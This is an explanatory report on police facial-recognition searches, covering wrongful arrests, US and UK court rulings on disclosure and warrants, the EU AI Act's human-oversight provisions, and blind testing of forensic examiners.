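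Adding the guidance to investigators' courses is the most promising of these steps, because it would reach the people with the weakest understanding before they request their first search. Mandatory training may not make operators much better at comparing faces, given how short courses have performed in experiments, but it could still teach them the rule about evidence. The Home Office could find out whether these steps work by repeating its survey in 2028 with a random sample of investigators as well as database users, and asking them what they would do next in a particular case.

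Forces need not wait for the courses to check what investigators understand. Biometric Update says that the inspection singled out West Yorkshire Police's case management software, FaceReveal, as effective. Such software could prompt investigators to record their independent evidence before marking a match as acted upon, and a supervisor could read the answer. An officer who wrote "I compared the photographs and they look the same" would reveal a misunderstanding in time for the supervisor to correct it.

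## What judges and other later readers of a match need to know

A supervisor can ask an officer in his own force how he confirmed a match, but a judge usually has only the officer's written account. The officer may also have received the match from another agency that knew more about it than he did. In 2025 such a match led to the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited.

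### How the lead reached a warrant in Fargo

In April and May 2025 a woman used false identity documents to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar fraud and had a licence for Clearview AI. According to Lipps's lawsuit, as reported in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, a West Fargo investigator searched with the photograph on a fake ID, and the software returned a picture of Lipps from social media.

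Fargo's detectives had asked West Fargo for help and received her name. They wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' security footage. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted the mistake in March 2026, a week after his department had said that it used the right safeguards. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), he said that the person who uses a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph.

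The software could therefore have matched the photograph correctly and still have led police to the wrong woman. A forger can copy a stranger's picture from the internet, and a correct match would then identify the stranger. No error rate includes this mistake, because it happens before the software compares any faces.

IBTimes UK's *Facial Recognition Error Wrongfully Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Six Months* reports that the detectives themselves compared the security footage with Lipps's driving licence photograph and thought the resemblance strong enough to pursue charges. Her lawyers say that the thief's features, build and tattoos were different. Even a real resemblance would have been weak evidence, because someone who uses another woman's photograph on a fake ID has to look enough like her to fool a bank clerk.

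By the time the case reached court, the account no longer included the fake ID. According to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the charging documents described Lipps as the suspect in the security videos, whom police had identified with facial recognition software. A judge reading this would naturally think the software had compared Lipps with the thief.

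Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, partly because of probation violations in an unrelated matter, and was then taken to North Dakota. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the charges, and she left jail on 24 December.

West Fargo's police say they never had enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Lipps's lawsuit claims that a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect and decided not to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. If that is true, a judge would have wanted to know that the agency most familiar with the match had the least confidence in it.

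No court has yet decided who was at fault. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo and its detective, Lucas Heck, deny that he presented the match as a positive identification or that he failed to investigate further. They admit that the department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no training in it.

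A judge could have asked what connected Lipps to North Dakota apart from her face. She lived about 1,200 miles away, and according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her lawsuit alleges that no bank employee had identified her and no transaction placed her there. The judge could also have asked which picture the software had searched with, but the detective might have given the wrong answer in good faith. Only West Fargo's search report could have confirmed which picture was used, so a judge should ask to see the report rather than rely on the officer's description.

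Fargo has since banned the use of other police departments' facial recognition. The ban would have stopped the Lipps match, but Fargo has no software of its own, so its leads will still come from searches by state and federal agencies. Relying on other agencies for searches is common. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* found that a regional centre in Ohio had run 975 searches for 158 police agencies in almost six months. Requiring agencies to send the search report, including the probe image, with every name would deal with the problem more directly.

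Sometimes a later reader does not learn that there was a match. Maryland police wrongly charged Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, with fraud after a lead from a bank's investigator. The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’* reports that the investigator told Montgomery County police about the face search, but they left it out when they sought charges. Williams did not find out about the search for years, and the ACLU says the time limit for a lawsuit has now passed.

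### What the defence won in State v. Arteaga

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with his gun. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a still, searched the department's databases and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee picked Arteaga from a photo line-up. So did the shop's manager, who was not there during the robbery but remembered an earlier visit by a man she thought was the robber.

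The failed search in New Jersey is weak evidence in Arteaga's favour, because he came from New York and his mugshot was in that city's system. A jury might still want to know about it, since each extra database gives police another chance of finding a look-alike.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items of information about the search. Prosecutors supplied two, and the trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the software had only produced a photograph and that the witnesses had identified the man. In June 2023, the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed her decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* and ordered prosecutors to hand over the other eleven. The judges pointed out that if police build a line-up around a mistaken match, the culprit will not be there for the witness to choose.

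Three years later, in a murder case, the state's highest court limited the ruling. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the thirteen items are not a checklist for every case. Prosecutors had to disclose which tools police had used and how, and he expected this to be the minimum in most cases. Disclosing trade secrets such as source code requires proof of a particular need. The court did not discuss every item separately, so the last column below is partly inferred from those two categories.

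| Item | What it can reveal | Position after *Miles* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software's name, maker, version and year | Whether anyone has tested this version | Disclose |
| 2. Source code | Programming errors | Only for a particular need |
| 3. Facial measurements used, and their weights | Which features produced the score | Unsettled |
| 4. Error rates and how they were measured | Whether the tests used images like this one | Disclose published figures |
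| 5. Results in NIST's tests | How the software compares with its rivals | Disclose |
| 6. Original probe image | Whether it shows the culprit, and how clearly | Disclose |
| 7. Edited copies and a list of the edits | Whether the match depends on something the camera did not record | Disclose |
| 8. Matching photograph, with rank and score | How old it is, and whether other people ranked higher | Disclose |
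| 9. Scale of the scores | What the number means | Disclose |
| 10. Candidate list, or its first 20 places | Who else resembled the culprit, and how closely | Disclose |
| 11. Size, sources and management of the database | How many look-alikes to expect, and who could not appear | Disclose the basic facts |
| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Doubts, and why the analyst rejected other candidates | Disclose |
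| 13. Analyst's name, training and qualifications | Whom to question, and whether anyone has tested that person's ability | Disclose |

The candidate list can help either side. In the *Miles* case, police searched with a picture from the Instagram account of a man known as "Fat Daddy". One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten, so his lawyer would want to ask about the candidates above him. Another returned five different photographs of Miles in the first five places, which is good evidence that he was the man in the Instagram picture. But that doesn't show that he fired the gun, and no witness identified him as the shooter.

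An expert could read every line of the source code without learning how well the software distinguishes faces, because in a neural network most of what determines a score is in the numbers learned during training. Testing the software on images as poor as the probe, whose correct matches are known, would be more informative. The third item may have no answer for modern software, which does not work from a list of facial measurements, although the judges in *Arteaga* described it as though it did.

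They also allowed the witnesses' identifications as evidence. New Jersey judges assess the photographs in a line-up by whether the suspect stands out from the others, regardless of why police suspected him. This test can miss the problem with Robert Williams's line-up, which is that a face search picks suspects because they look like the culprit. A judge can't see that by comparing the six photographs with one another.

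Arteaga never received the information he had won the right to see. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because police in another state had made the match. They had not made this argument on appeal. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could return to his children. His plea does not establish whether the match was correct.

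Tamar Lerer, the public defender who argued his appeal, said prosecutors were still telling defence lawyers to obtain such records themselves. In the *Miles* case, the defence received four pages of search results, and the state police had no record of the request. Police can avoid this by obtaining the full search report before they act on a name. Doing so would also have corrected the mistake in Fargo.

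### Leads that the prosecution does not use at trial

Prosecutors in the *Miles* case argued that the search was irrelevant. An informant had recognised Fat Daddy in street footage before anyone ran the search. Miles's sister, his former girlfriend and a local man later identified him in other footage. The State of New Jersey told the court that officers would have spoken to those three even without the search. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), added that prosecutors did not intend to use the software's results at trial.

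This argument is reasonable. Police follow up many tips from neighbours and anonymous callers, and trials would take far longer if the defence could investigate all of them. If phone records and DNA place a man at a murder, it matters little how police first heard of him.

But the defence cannot tell whether the other evidence is independent unless it knows about the match. Miles's sister can recognise her brother without the software, whereas the witnesses in *Arteaga* chose from line-ups that police had built around the search result. A prosecutor could describe both simply as witness identifications, and only someone who knew the order of events would see the difference. Even in *Miles*, the other evidence was not fully independent, because police later showed the informant a mugshot of Miles that they had apparently found through the search. An undisclosed candidate list may also include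 the real culprit.

Disclosing the basic facts also takes little effort. New Jersey's Attorney General, who opposed wider disclosure, accepted that prosecutors should reveal which image police had searched with, what matches they found and the context, but would have required a "strong need" for anything more. The case for secrecy is stronger for source code, which is commercially valuable and would help few defendants, so the court's compromise seems sensible.

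### The disputed warrant in State v. Tolbert

Disclosure before trial comes too late to prevent a mistaken arrest or search. When a judge considers a warrant, the suspect is not there to point out what the officer has omitted.

On 14 February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland, Ohio, filmed a man shooting another, who later died. The gunman ran towards the building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and gait go from that area to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's cameras to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which runs Clearview AI searches for police. The centre's report named Qeyeon Tolbert, and detectives learned that he was on parole at an apartment in that building.

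Detective Michael Legg asked for a warrant to search the apartment. He wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect. He did not mention facial recognition or the centre's warning that the result was an investigative lead that officers had to verify independently. A judge signed the warrant the same day, and police found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

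If the match was correct, Tolbert was the man in the shop. The detectives linked that man to the gunman by comparing their appearance and walk, and no face search had tested that link. The word "identification" hid both this untested link and the uncertainty of the match.

In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle excluded everything police had found, in a two-sentence order from the Cuyahoga County Court of Common Pleas (2025). At the hearing he had compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant and wondered how much the judge who signed the warrant had known about the Fusion Center. The comparison is useful because judges already know how to assess a tip. They ask how the informant knows, whether he is reliable and what police have confirmed independently. For a face search, they can ask which picture the analyst used, how well the search works with such pictures, and what evidence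 there is besides the resemblance.

The state appealed, and Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the order in September 2025 without deciding whether the warrant was valid. Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, explained that McMonagle had not ruled on whether the affidavit (Legg's sworn statement) contained false statements or misleading omissions. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defence must prove that an officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the statement and decides whether the rest would have justified the warrant. An omission counts only if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly risked doing so, and the missing fact would have defeated the application.

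Legg's affidavit is a close case under this test. Without the match, it still described a gunman running towards the building and a similar man using its front entrance six days later. That might justify a search, because a warrant to search a home does not require the suspect's name. But the link to a particular apartment came from the match, through Tolbert's parole record. Tolbert's lawyers also say the footage shows the suspect entering a different building on the night of the shooting, which Legg did not mention.

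Prosecutors had filed a second appeal by April 2026, and News 5 Cleveland later reported that the evidence had been suppressed, so the trial court appears to have ruled for Tolbert again. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and its allies, accuses Legg of having "scrubbed" the technology from his affidavit. The first appeal ended with an instruction to reconsider and established no general rule about warrants that rest on a match.

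The centre's warning may have encouraged the omission. It prohibited officers from using the results in "any court filing" or sharing them outside their agency. An officer who followed those instructions could not tell a judge that he had used a face search, or how uncertain the result was. Agencies should instead require officers to include the report with any warrant request, as Detroit now does.

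### Why human review was not enough in Bridges

A judge may be reassured to hear that a trained officer confirmed a match. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered whether such a check could make up for a failure to investigate bias in the software. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider the need to eliminate discrimination, and a lower court thought the force had done so, partly because officers acted on an alert only if a person agreed with it.

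The Court of Appeal disagreed. The duty required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software might be biased. Checking each alert does not do that, because a reviewer who sees one pair of faces at a time cannot tell whether the system wrongly flags women more often than men. The judges added that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, a danger that English criminal courts have warned juries about since the 1970s.

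An officer testified that he saw no sign of bias in the alerts. But the force deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger one, so nobody knew who had walked past the cameras. The alerts alone cannot show whether women are more likely than men to set off a false alert. Suppose half of the false alerts involve women. If half of the passers-by were women, both sexes were equally likely to set one off. If only a quarter were, a woman was three times as likely as a man to do so.

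The company that supplied the software refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of the training data. The court found this understandable but held that the force could not leave its own legal duty to the company. It found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was.

The reasoning in *Bridges* applies to anyone who reads a match later, although the case concerned a police force's general duties and so does not decide whether a particular match is good evidence. A human reviewer's agreement does not show how often the software makes mistakes with people like the suspect, particularly since the closest look-alikes tend to fool both the software and the reviewer.

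### Questions for a warrant and for a trial

A judge can ask most of the important questions without any knowledge of statistics.

| Stage | Question | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Did a face search produce this name, and may I see the report? | Procedure |
| Warrant | Which picture did the analyst search with, and how do police know it shows the culprit? | Procedure |
| Warrant | What evidence remains without the match and anything that only repeats the resemblance? | Law |
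| Warrant | Has anyone checked where the suspect was at the time? | Procedure |
| Warrant | How many people were in the database, and how much can a match from it add? | Statistics |
| Trial | Has the defence received the original image, any edited versions and the candidate list? | Law |
| Trial | Did the reviewers and witnesses know about the match before they gave their opinions? | Procedure |
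| Trial | How often do this software and its reviewers name a stranger when the image is this poor? | Statistics |
| Trial | Has anyone tested the software for bias, at the settings police used? | Law and statistics |
| Trial | Has a witness described the similarity score as a probability? | Statistics |

Judges need statistics when they have to decide how much other evidence adds to a match. Suppose that a search of a very large database returns the culprit and two strangers who look equally like him. Without other evidence, each has a one in three chance of being the culprit. At the rates in the earlier line-up example (60% for the culprit and 50% for a look-alike), an eyewitness who picks one of them raises his chance only to about 38%. Suppose instead that the culprit drove a model of car that one person in 50 owns, and the suspect owns one. His chance of being the culprit rises to about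 96%, because looking like the culprit doesn't make a stranger more likely to own that car.

These invented numbers illustrate why a judge should care more about the kind of additional evidence than the amount. They also illustrate how a match can be valuable. Without one, a car that one person in 50 owns would be very weak evidence against someone picked at random from a city.

### Proposed evidence rules and the education of judges

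US federal rulemakers have proposed a new rule of evidence for machine-generated material, Rule 707, which they published for comment in August 2025. If a party offered such material without an expert witness, the court would have to test its reliability as it does for expert testimony, by examining the data, the method and how well the method was applied. No such rule is in force, and under the usual timetable this one could not take effect before December 2027.

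Rule 707 would not apply to warrants. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply when a judge issues an arrest or search warrant, or to grand jury proceedings. State courts, which handled the Lipps, Arteaga, Miles and Tolbert cases, have their own rules. Even in a federal trial, Rule 707 would matter only if a party offered the match as evidence, and police usually treat a match as a lead. Ohio's prosecutors said they would not use the facial recognition result at Tolbert's trial, so the court held no hearing on whether the technology was reliable.

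Judges who consider warrants therefore need to know what to ask, but they do not need to be good at comparing faces. A short course could teach them the questions in the table and the reasons for them. The course should use real affidavits like Legg's, in which a judge has to notice that "identification" might mean a face search.

A standard warrant form would help even judges who had not taken the course. It could require every officer to state whether a face search contributed to the suspect's identification and, if so, to attach the search report. An officer who knowingly answered "no" after using one would have made a false statement, which is easier to prove under *Franks* than an intent to mislead by omission.

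## How the EU AI Act defines a competent overseer

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to do. It applies to American and British developers who sell to police in the EU, though it does not govern arrests in Detroit or London. Applied to face-search reviewers, its oversight provisions cover statistical knowledge fairly well but contain almost nothing about the ability to compare faces.

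The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces its definitions of both. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. For a face search, the provider is usually the software developer and the deployer is usually the police force, though a force that commissions its own system can be both.

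The Act's term for a retrospective face search is "post-remote biometric identification". All remote biometric identification is on its list of high-risk uses, but a passport gate that only confirms that travellers are who they claim to be is not. Fingerprints are also biometric data, but the definition of "remote" leaves it unclear whether a search with a crime-scene print is covered.

### The five abilities in Article 14

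Article 14(4) requires the developer to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provision does not mention candidate lists or similarity scores, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Point | Overseers must be able to | What this means for a face-search reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice unexpected behaviour | Know how small, blurred or turned a face can be before the software stops finding the right person |
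| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Judge the faces before looking at the scores, and treat "none of them" as a normal answer |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score is not a probability, and that a list can be full of strangers |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse a poor probe image, or reject every candidate |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt | Suspend a live search that keeps raising wrong alerts, or withdraw a name that has already gone to an investigator |

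Jennifer Coulson, who ran the search that named Robert Williams, did not meet point (a), because she ignored that two algorithms disagreed about him. But the developers' instructions might not have helped her, because each company describes its own product and neither has to explain what a disagreement between the two means.

A person needs authority as well as knowledge to disregard a result. The detectives who questioned Williams could see that he was not the man in the picture, but said they had no power to release him.

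Point (e) requires only that someone can halt the system, such as with a stop button. This fits a retrospective search poorly, because the search takes seconds and ends before the reviewer starts work. The harm comes later, as the name passes from one person to the next. A useful equivalent of a stop button would let the reviewer recall a lead from everyone who had received it.

The list does not require the reviewer to be good at comparing faces, so she could understand the software's limits, distrust its scores and still accept a close look-alike. It also does not require her to know what police may do with a match, although that knowledge could have prevented Williams's arrest at several points. The Act relies on the police force's duties to cover both.

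### Two reviewers, with an exception for police

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The exception applies only where a country's law provides for it. It makes most sense for a live search, where an officer who waits for a second opinion may lose a wanted person in the crowd. A retrospective search is rarely so urgent, but a country could exempt both, because the exception does not distinguish between them.

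Even where the rule applies, it may add little if the second reviewer knows the first one's answer, as in the Mayfield and Williams cases. "Separately" could mean that the second reviewer must work without knowing that answer, or only that each reviewer records a decision. The Act's preamble supports the weaker reading, because it suggests that recording the two checks in the system's logs could be enough.

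### What the police force must do

Article 26(2), reproduced in full in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the force to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The article lists competence and training separately, so a certificate of attendance should not satisfy both. This fits the evidence that short courses do not improve face matching. Support could reasonably include enough time for each candidate list and access to a face examiner.

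The force must also follow the developer's instructions and, where it controls the input, make sure the input is relevant to the system's purpose. Police choose the probe image, so a search with a photograph of Woody Harrelson would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

Under Article 26(10), police who use retrospective identification in a criminal investigation to look for a particular suspect or convicted person need permission from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must ask beforehand or within 48 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search.

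However, police need no permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect, such as a thief filmed by a shop's camera, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A judge would not have had to approve the search that produced Williams's name, even though searches for an unknown culprit are the most likely to bring someone unconnected to the crime under suspicion.

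A later sentence offers more protection in such cases by barring police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. This would prevent an arrest on a match alone. But Donald Bussa had a match and a line-up, so the prohibition might not have stopped him. Detroit's new rule explicitly makes that combination insufficient.

European judges could read "solely" more strictly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses *SCHUFA*, a ruling on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice. Under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, the court treated a decision as automated if the score had been decisive, even though a person could have decided otherwise. By the same reasoning, an arrest after a line-up that police had built around a match might rest "solely" on the match. This is only a possible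 argument, and a reviewer or detective could not be expected to work it out from the text of the Act. Member states may pass stricter laws on retrospective identification, and a rule like Detroit's would settle the question.

Police must also document every use in the case file. Police in Maryland left out the face search when they sought charges in Kimberlee Williams's case, and this rule would have made that harder. The data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products can request these records, but Article 26 gives the defence no right to them. Police may delete the software's own logs after six months if they consider that period appropriate. Robert Williams was arrested ten months after the search, by which time logs kept for only six months could have been deleted.

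### What the developer must measure and disclose

A reviewer cannot know the limits of the software unless someone has measured them and told her the results. Article 15 requires the developer to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare it, with the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover:

- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy;
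- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put people's rights at risk;
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input;
- where applicable, information that helps the user interpret the output;
- the measures for human oversight.

A blurred frame from a shop camera is certainly a foreseeable circumstance for a police product. A developer might try to comply by warning that poor images can reduce accuracy, but a reviewer can't use that warning to judge the picture in front of her. In tests by Pangelinan and colleagues, software that worked well on good mugshots failed almost completely on very small faces. A developer could truthfully report the good results with a general warning, and the reviewer still wouldn't know how much accuracy fell or at what face size it began to fall.

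Useful instructions would give results at several levels of resolution, blur and head turn. They would report how often the system ranked the right person first when that person was in the gallery, and what scores it gave to strangers when that person was not. A police force could then set a minimum standard for probe images, and a reviewer could apply it.

Regulators can use the Act's definitions to justify demanding these figures. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the developer's sales material helps define that purpose. A developer who advertises software for use with security footage, but reports its accuracy only on mugshots, has not declared the software's performance for its advertised use. Foreseeable misuse should also include searches with edited or substituted faces, since New York police have run both.

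The developer cannot measure everything, because the number of false matches per search depends on the size of the force's gallery and the threshold it chooses, and the number that remain after review depends on the force's reviewers. The developer can publish figures for galleries of several sizes, but the force has to test its own combination of images, settings and people. Article 15 concerns the accuracy of the system and does not expressly require anyone to measure how often the software and its reviewers make the same mistake.

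The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, strengthens disclosure when a buyer adapts a system for a new purpose. For example, if a police force adapts a company's face-matching software for sorting photographs to search for suspects, the force becomes the provider and takes on a developer's duties. Under the amendment, the company must then tell the force about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The company can now be fined if it does not.

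The rule does not apply if the company has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. It also covers only failures the company knows about. A company that has never tested its software on poor-quality images has no results to pass on, so the access for testing may be more useful to police than the disclosure.

### What changed in 2026

The same regulation postponed Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but did not change their wording.

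| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for a new face search system | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for a public authority's older system whose design has not significantly changed | By 2 August 2030 |

The EU's reasons for the delay were that technical standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The last row may matter most to police. The extra time applies to a type and model of system, so a force could apparently buy an existing design in 2028 and still have until 2030. A significant change to the design ends this concession, and a force that replaced its algorithm might lose it. (The EU's large border and asylum databases have a separate timetable.)

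Until the high-risk duties apply, Article 4 is the main provision on what staff must know, and it has become weaker. The original wording, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required developers and users to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee a specific level in any individual. The European Union says the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

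That is a fair reason to be lenient with a small firm that uses a chatbot, but it is less convincing for a police force whose staff can have people arrested. A force might now satisfy Article 4 by providing a suitable course, even if some of its reviewers learned nothing from it.

The new wording does not weaken Article 26(2), because the sentence about guarantees refers only to the literacy duty. Once Article 26 applies, a force that has offered everyone training can still break the law by assigning an incompetent reviewer.

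The literacy duty also does not cover judges who only read a match, for example when considering a police warrant, because it applies to an organisation's staff and others who operate or use AI on its behalf. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) offers questions that courts and law firms could use to plan their training, but it focuses on AI that they use themselves, such as tools that predict the outcome of a case. A judge could understand those tools well and still not think to ask which picture the police used for the search.

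The European Commission, the EU's executive, must issue guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, and the 2026 regulation extended this task to Article 26. The Commission could therefore use them to explain what "necessary competence" means. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft guidelines on two other subjects, the classification of high-risk systems and the transparency duties in Article 50.

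Technical standards may have more influence than guidelines. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, regulators presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard that required only a warning about automation bias would make it hard to demand anything better.

### Can a law make reviewers aware of their bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they doubt that it assigns the duty to address it to the right people. The explicit obligation falls on the developer, who controls the screen and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and whether anyone holds the reviewer to account, and the police force controls much of this. They argue that Article 26(2) should oblige the force to act as well, because what counts as "necessary competence"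 under that article depends partly on Article 14.

Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to notify people that automation bias exists. Experiments suggest that notifying them would not be enough, since telling volunteers how accurate the software was did not help them recognise its false matches. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the measures must make the bias less likely.

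A breach would be hard to prove after a wrongful arrest, because one wrong decision does not show that the reviewer deferred to the software. She might have made the same mistake without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who would examine the working conditions and records, such as timestamps that show how long each decision took. If a reviewer accepted a candidate three seconds after opening a list of fifty, that would suggest she had not examined the list carefully.

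The other difficulty they raise is that someone has to know what the unbiased answer would have been. In their example of software that selects people for job interviews, the developer, the employer and a court may disagree about whether the outcome was fair. Face searches are easier in this respect, because two photographs either show the same person or do not, and a tester can arrange to know which. A police force can therefore measure automation bias among its own reviewers, even if nobody can prove that the bias caused a particular arrest.

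Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that reviewers may trust software too little. The Act names only the tendency to trust it too much, so a developer might comply by encouraging reviewers to reject the software's results. In a police search, this would protect innocent people but let some culprits escape.

Some systems may avoid these duties. Article 6 allows a developer to conclude that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that software meant only to support a decision can still influence it. An ordinary face search is unlikely to qualify for this exception, because the software chooses the candidates before anyone has assessed them. A tool that checks an examiner's finished comparison might qualify more easily.

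They mainly propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that developers have to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the "gold standard", but they expect little support for such a costly requirement across all high-risk systems. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. Cost is a weaker objection for face searches than for most other uses, because many police forces do the same task and could share the work of preparing a test.

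### Ben Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green thinks that duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The promise of oversight still reassures the public and legislators, so agencies can adopt flawed software without dealing with its flaws, and they and their suppliers can avoid responsibility when it causes harm.

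The British police database is a good example of his concern. The Home Office relied on human checks to make up for bias in the software, but published no measurement of whether the checks did so.

Still, even untrained volunteers in the experiments rejected most of the hardest false matches, so if police are going to run a search anyway, removing the reviewer would put more innocent people under suspicion. Green's argument is stronger where a search is allowed only because someone will review the results. A legislature that would otherwise have banned searches with very poor images might permit them because a trained person will check the results, even though that person may be unable to tell the faces apart. In that case the duty could lead to more wrongful arrests than it prevents.

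Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. His proposal therefore allows human review that has passed a test. A police force could count review as a safeguard only to the extent that its own reviewers had shown they could catch false matches when working with its own software and typical images.

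### Whether the Act requires a test

The Act requires effective oversight and competent people, but leaves open how a developer or a police force should show that it has them. It does not expressly require anyone to test reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier come close to finding an implied duty, arguing that the requirement for effective oversight is meaningless if nobody assesses whether measures to raise awareness have worked.

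Regulators could ask for test results without a change in the law. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system such as a face search. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work, and the body normally sends the results to the supervising authority on a standard form, which the Commission's AI Office is responsible for designing. The office could include a question about how often reviewers accepted false matches in a test and what the images were like, so that a force without an answer would have to say so before its first search.

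The harmonised standards and the guidelines on Article 26 could recommend the same thing, and a national law on retrospective identification could require it. Someone would still have to decide how many false matches a competent reviewer may accept, because the Act gives no figure.

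## Testing a reviewer with cases whose answers are known

Anyone setting a limit on how many false matches a competent reviewer may accept must first count how many reviewers accept now. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that works mainly for the city's police, began doing this with fingerprint examiners in November 2017. Its staff invent crimes, leave their own fingerprints as evidence and send the cases to the examiners as ordinary work. The examiners know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

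### How the test cases reach the examiners

The laboratory's Quality Division, which is separate from the examiners and reports directly to senior management, prepares the cases (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). A volunteer presses his fingers onto a clean surface, sometimes twisting them to distort the print. Staff lift the print with powder and tape onto the kind of card Houston police use. They add a case number from the police records system, an invented offence, an address chosen from an online map and a sketch of where an officer supposedly found the print.

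The Division also has to control what a search can find. Five sets of staff prints went into the local fingerprint database under false names. The invented offences are always crimes such as burglary and car theft, because examiners search prints from these only in the local database. The state and federal databases hold every employee's prints, so a search there could expose the test.

Fingerprint cards go for analysis automatically, under an agreement with the police. The laboratory also tests its drug and firearms analysts this way, but their cases need a request from a police officer. The Division submits the request in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this, then tells him about the test so that he doesn't reveal it if an analyst contacts him with a question.

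By the end of 2018, the Quality Division had submitted 120 fingerprint comparison test cases, and the examiners had completed 107. They recognized one as a test, because the records showed that the Quality Division had handled the evidence. Drug analysts recognized 31 of their 284 completed tests. In other sections, some tests were recognized by their neat handwriting, so the staff who prepared the tests began writing with their non-dominant hand. One firearms examiner guessed correctly that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

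Anyone who correctly reports a test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and anyone who reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. This encourages staff to share their suspicions, but the number of reports still leaves out anyone who suspected a test and kept quiet.

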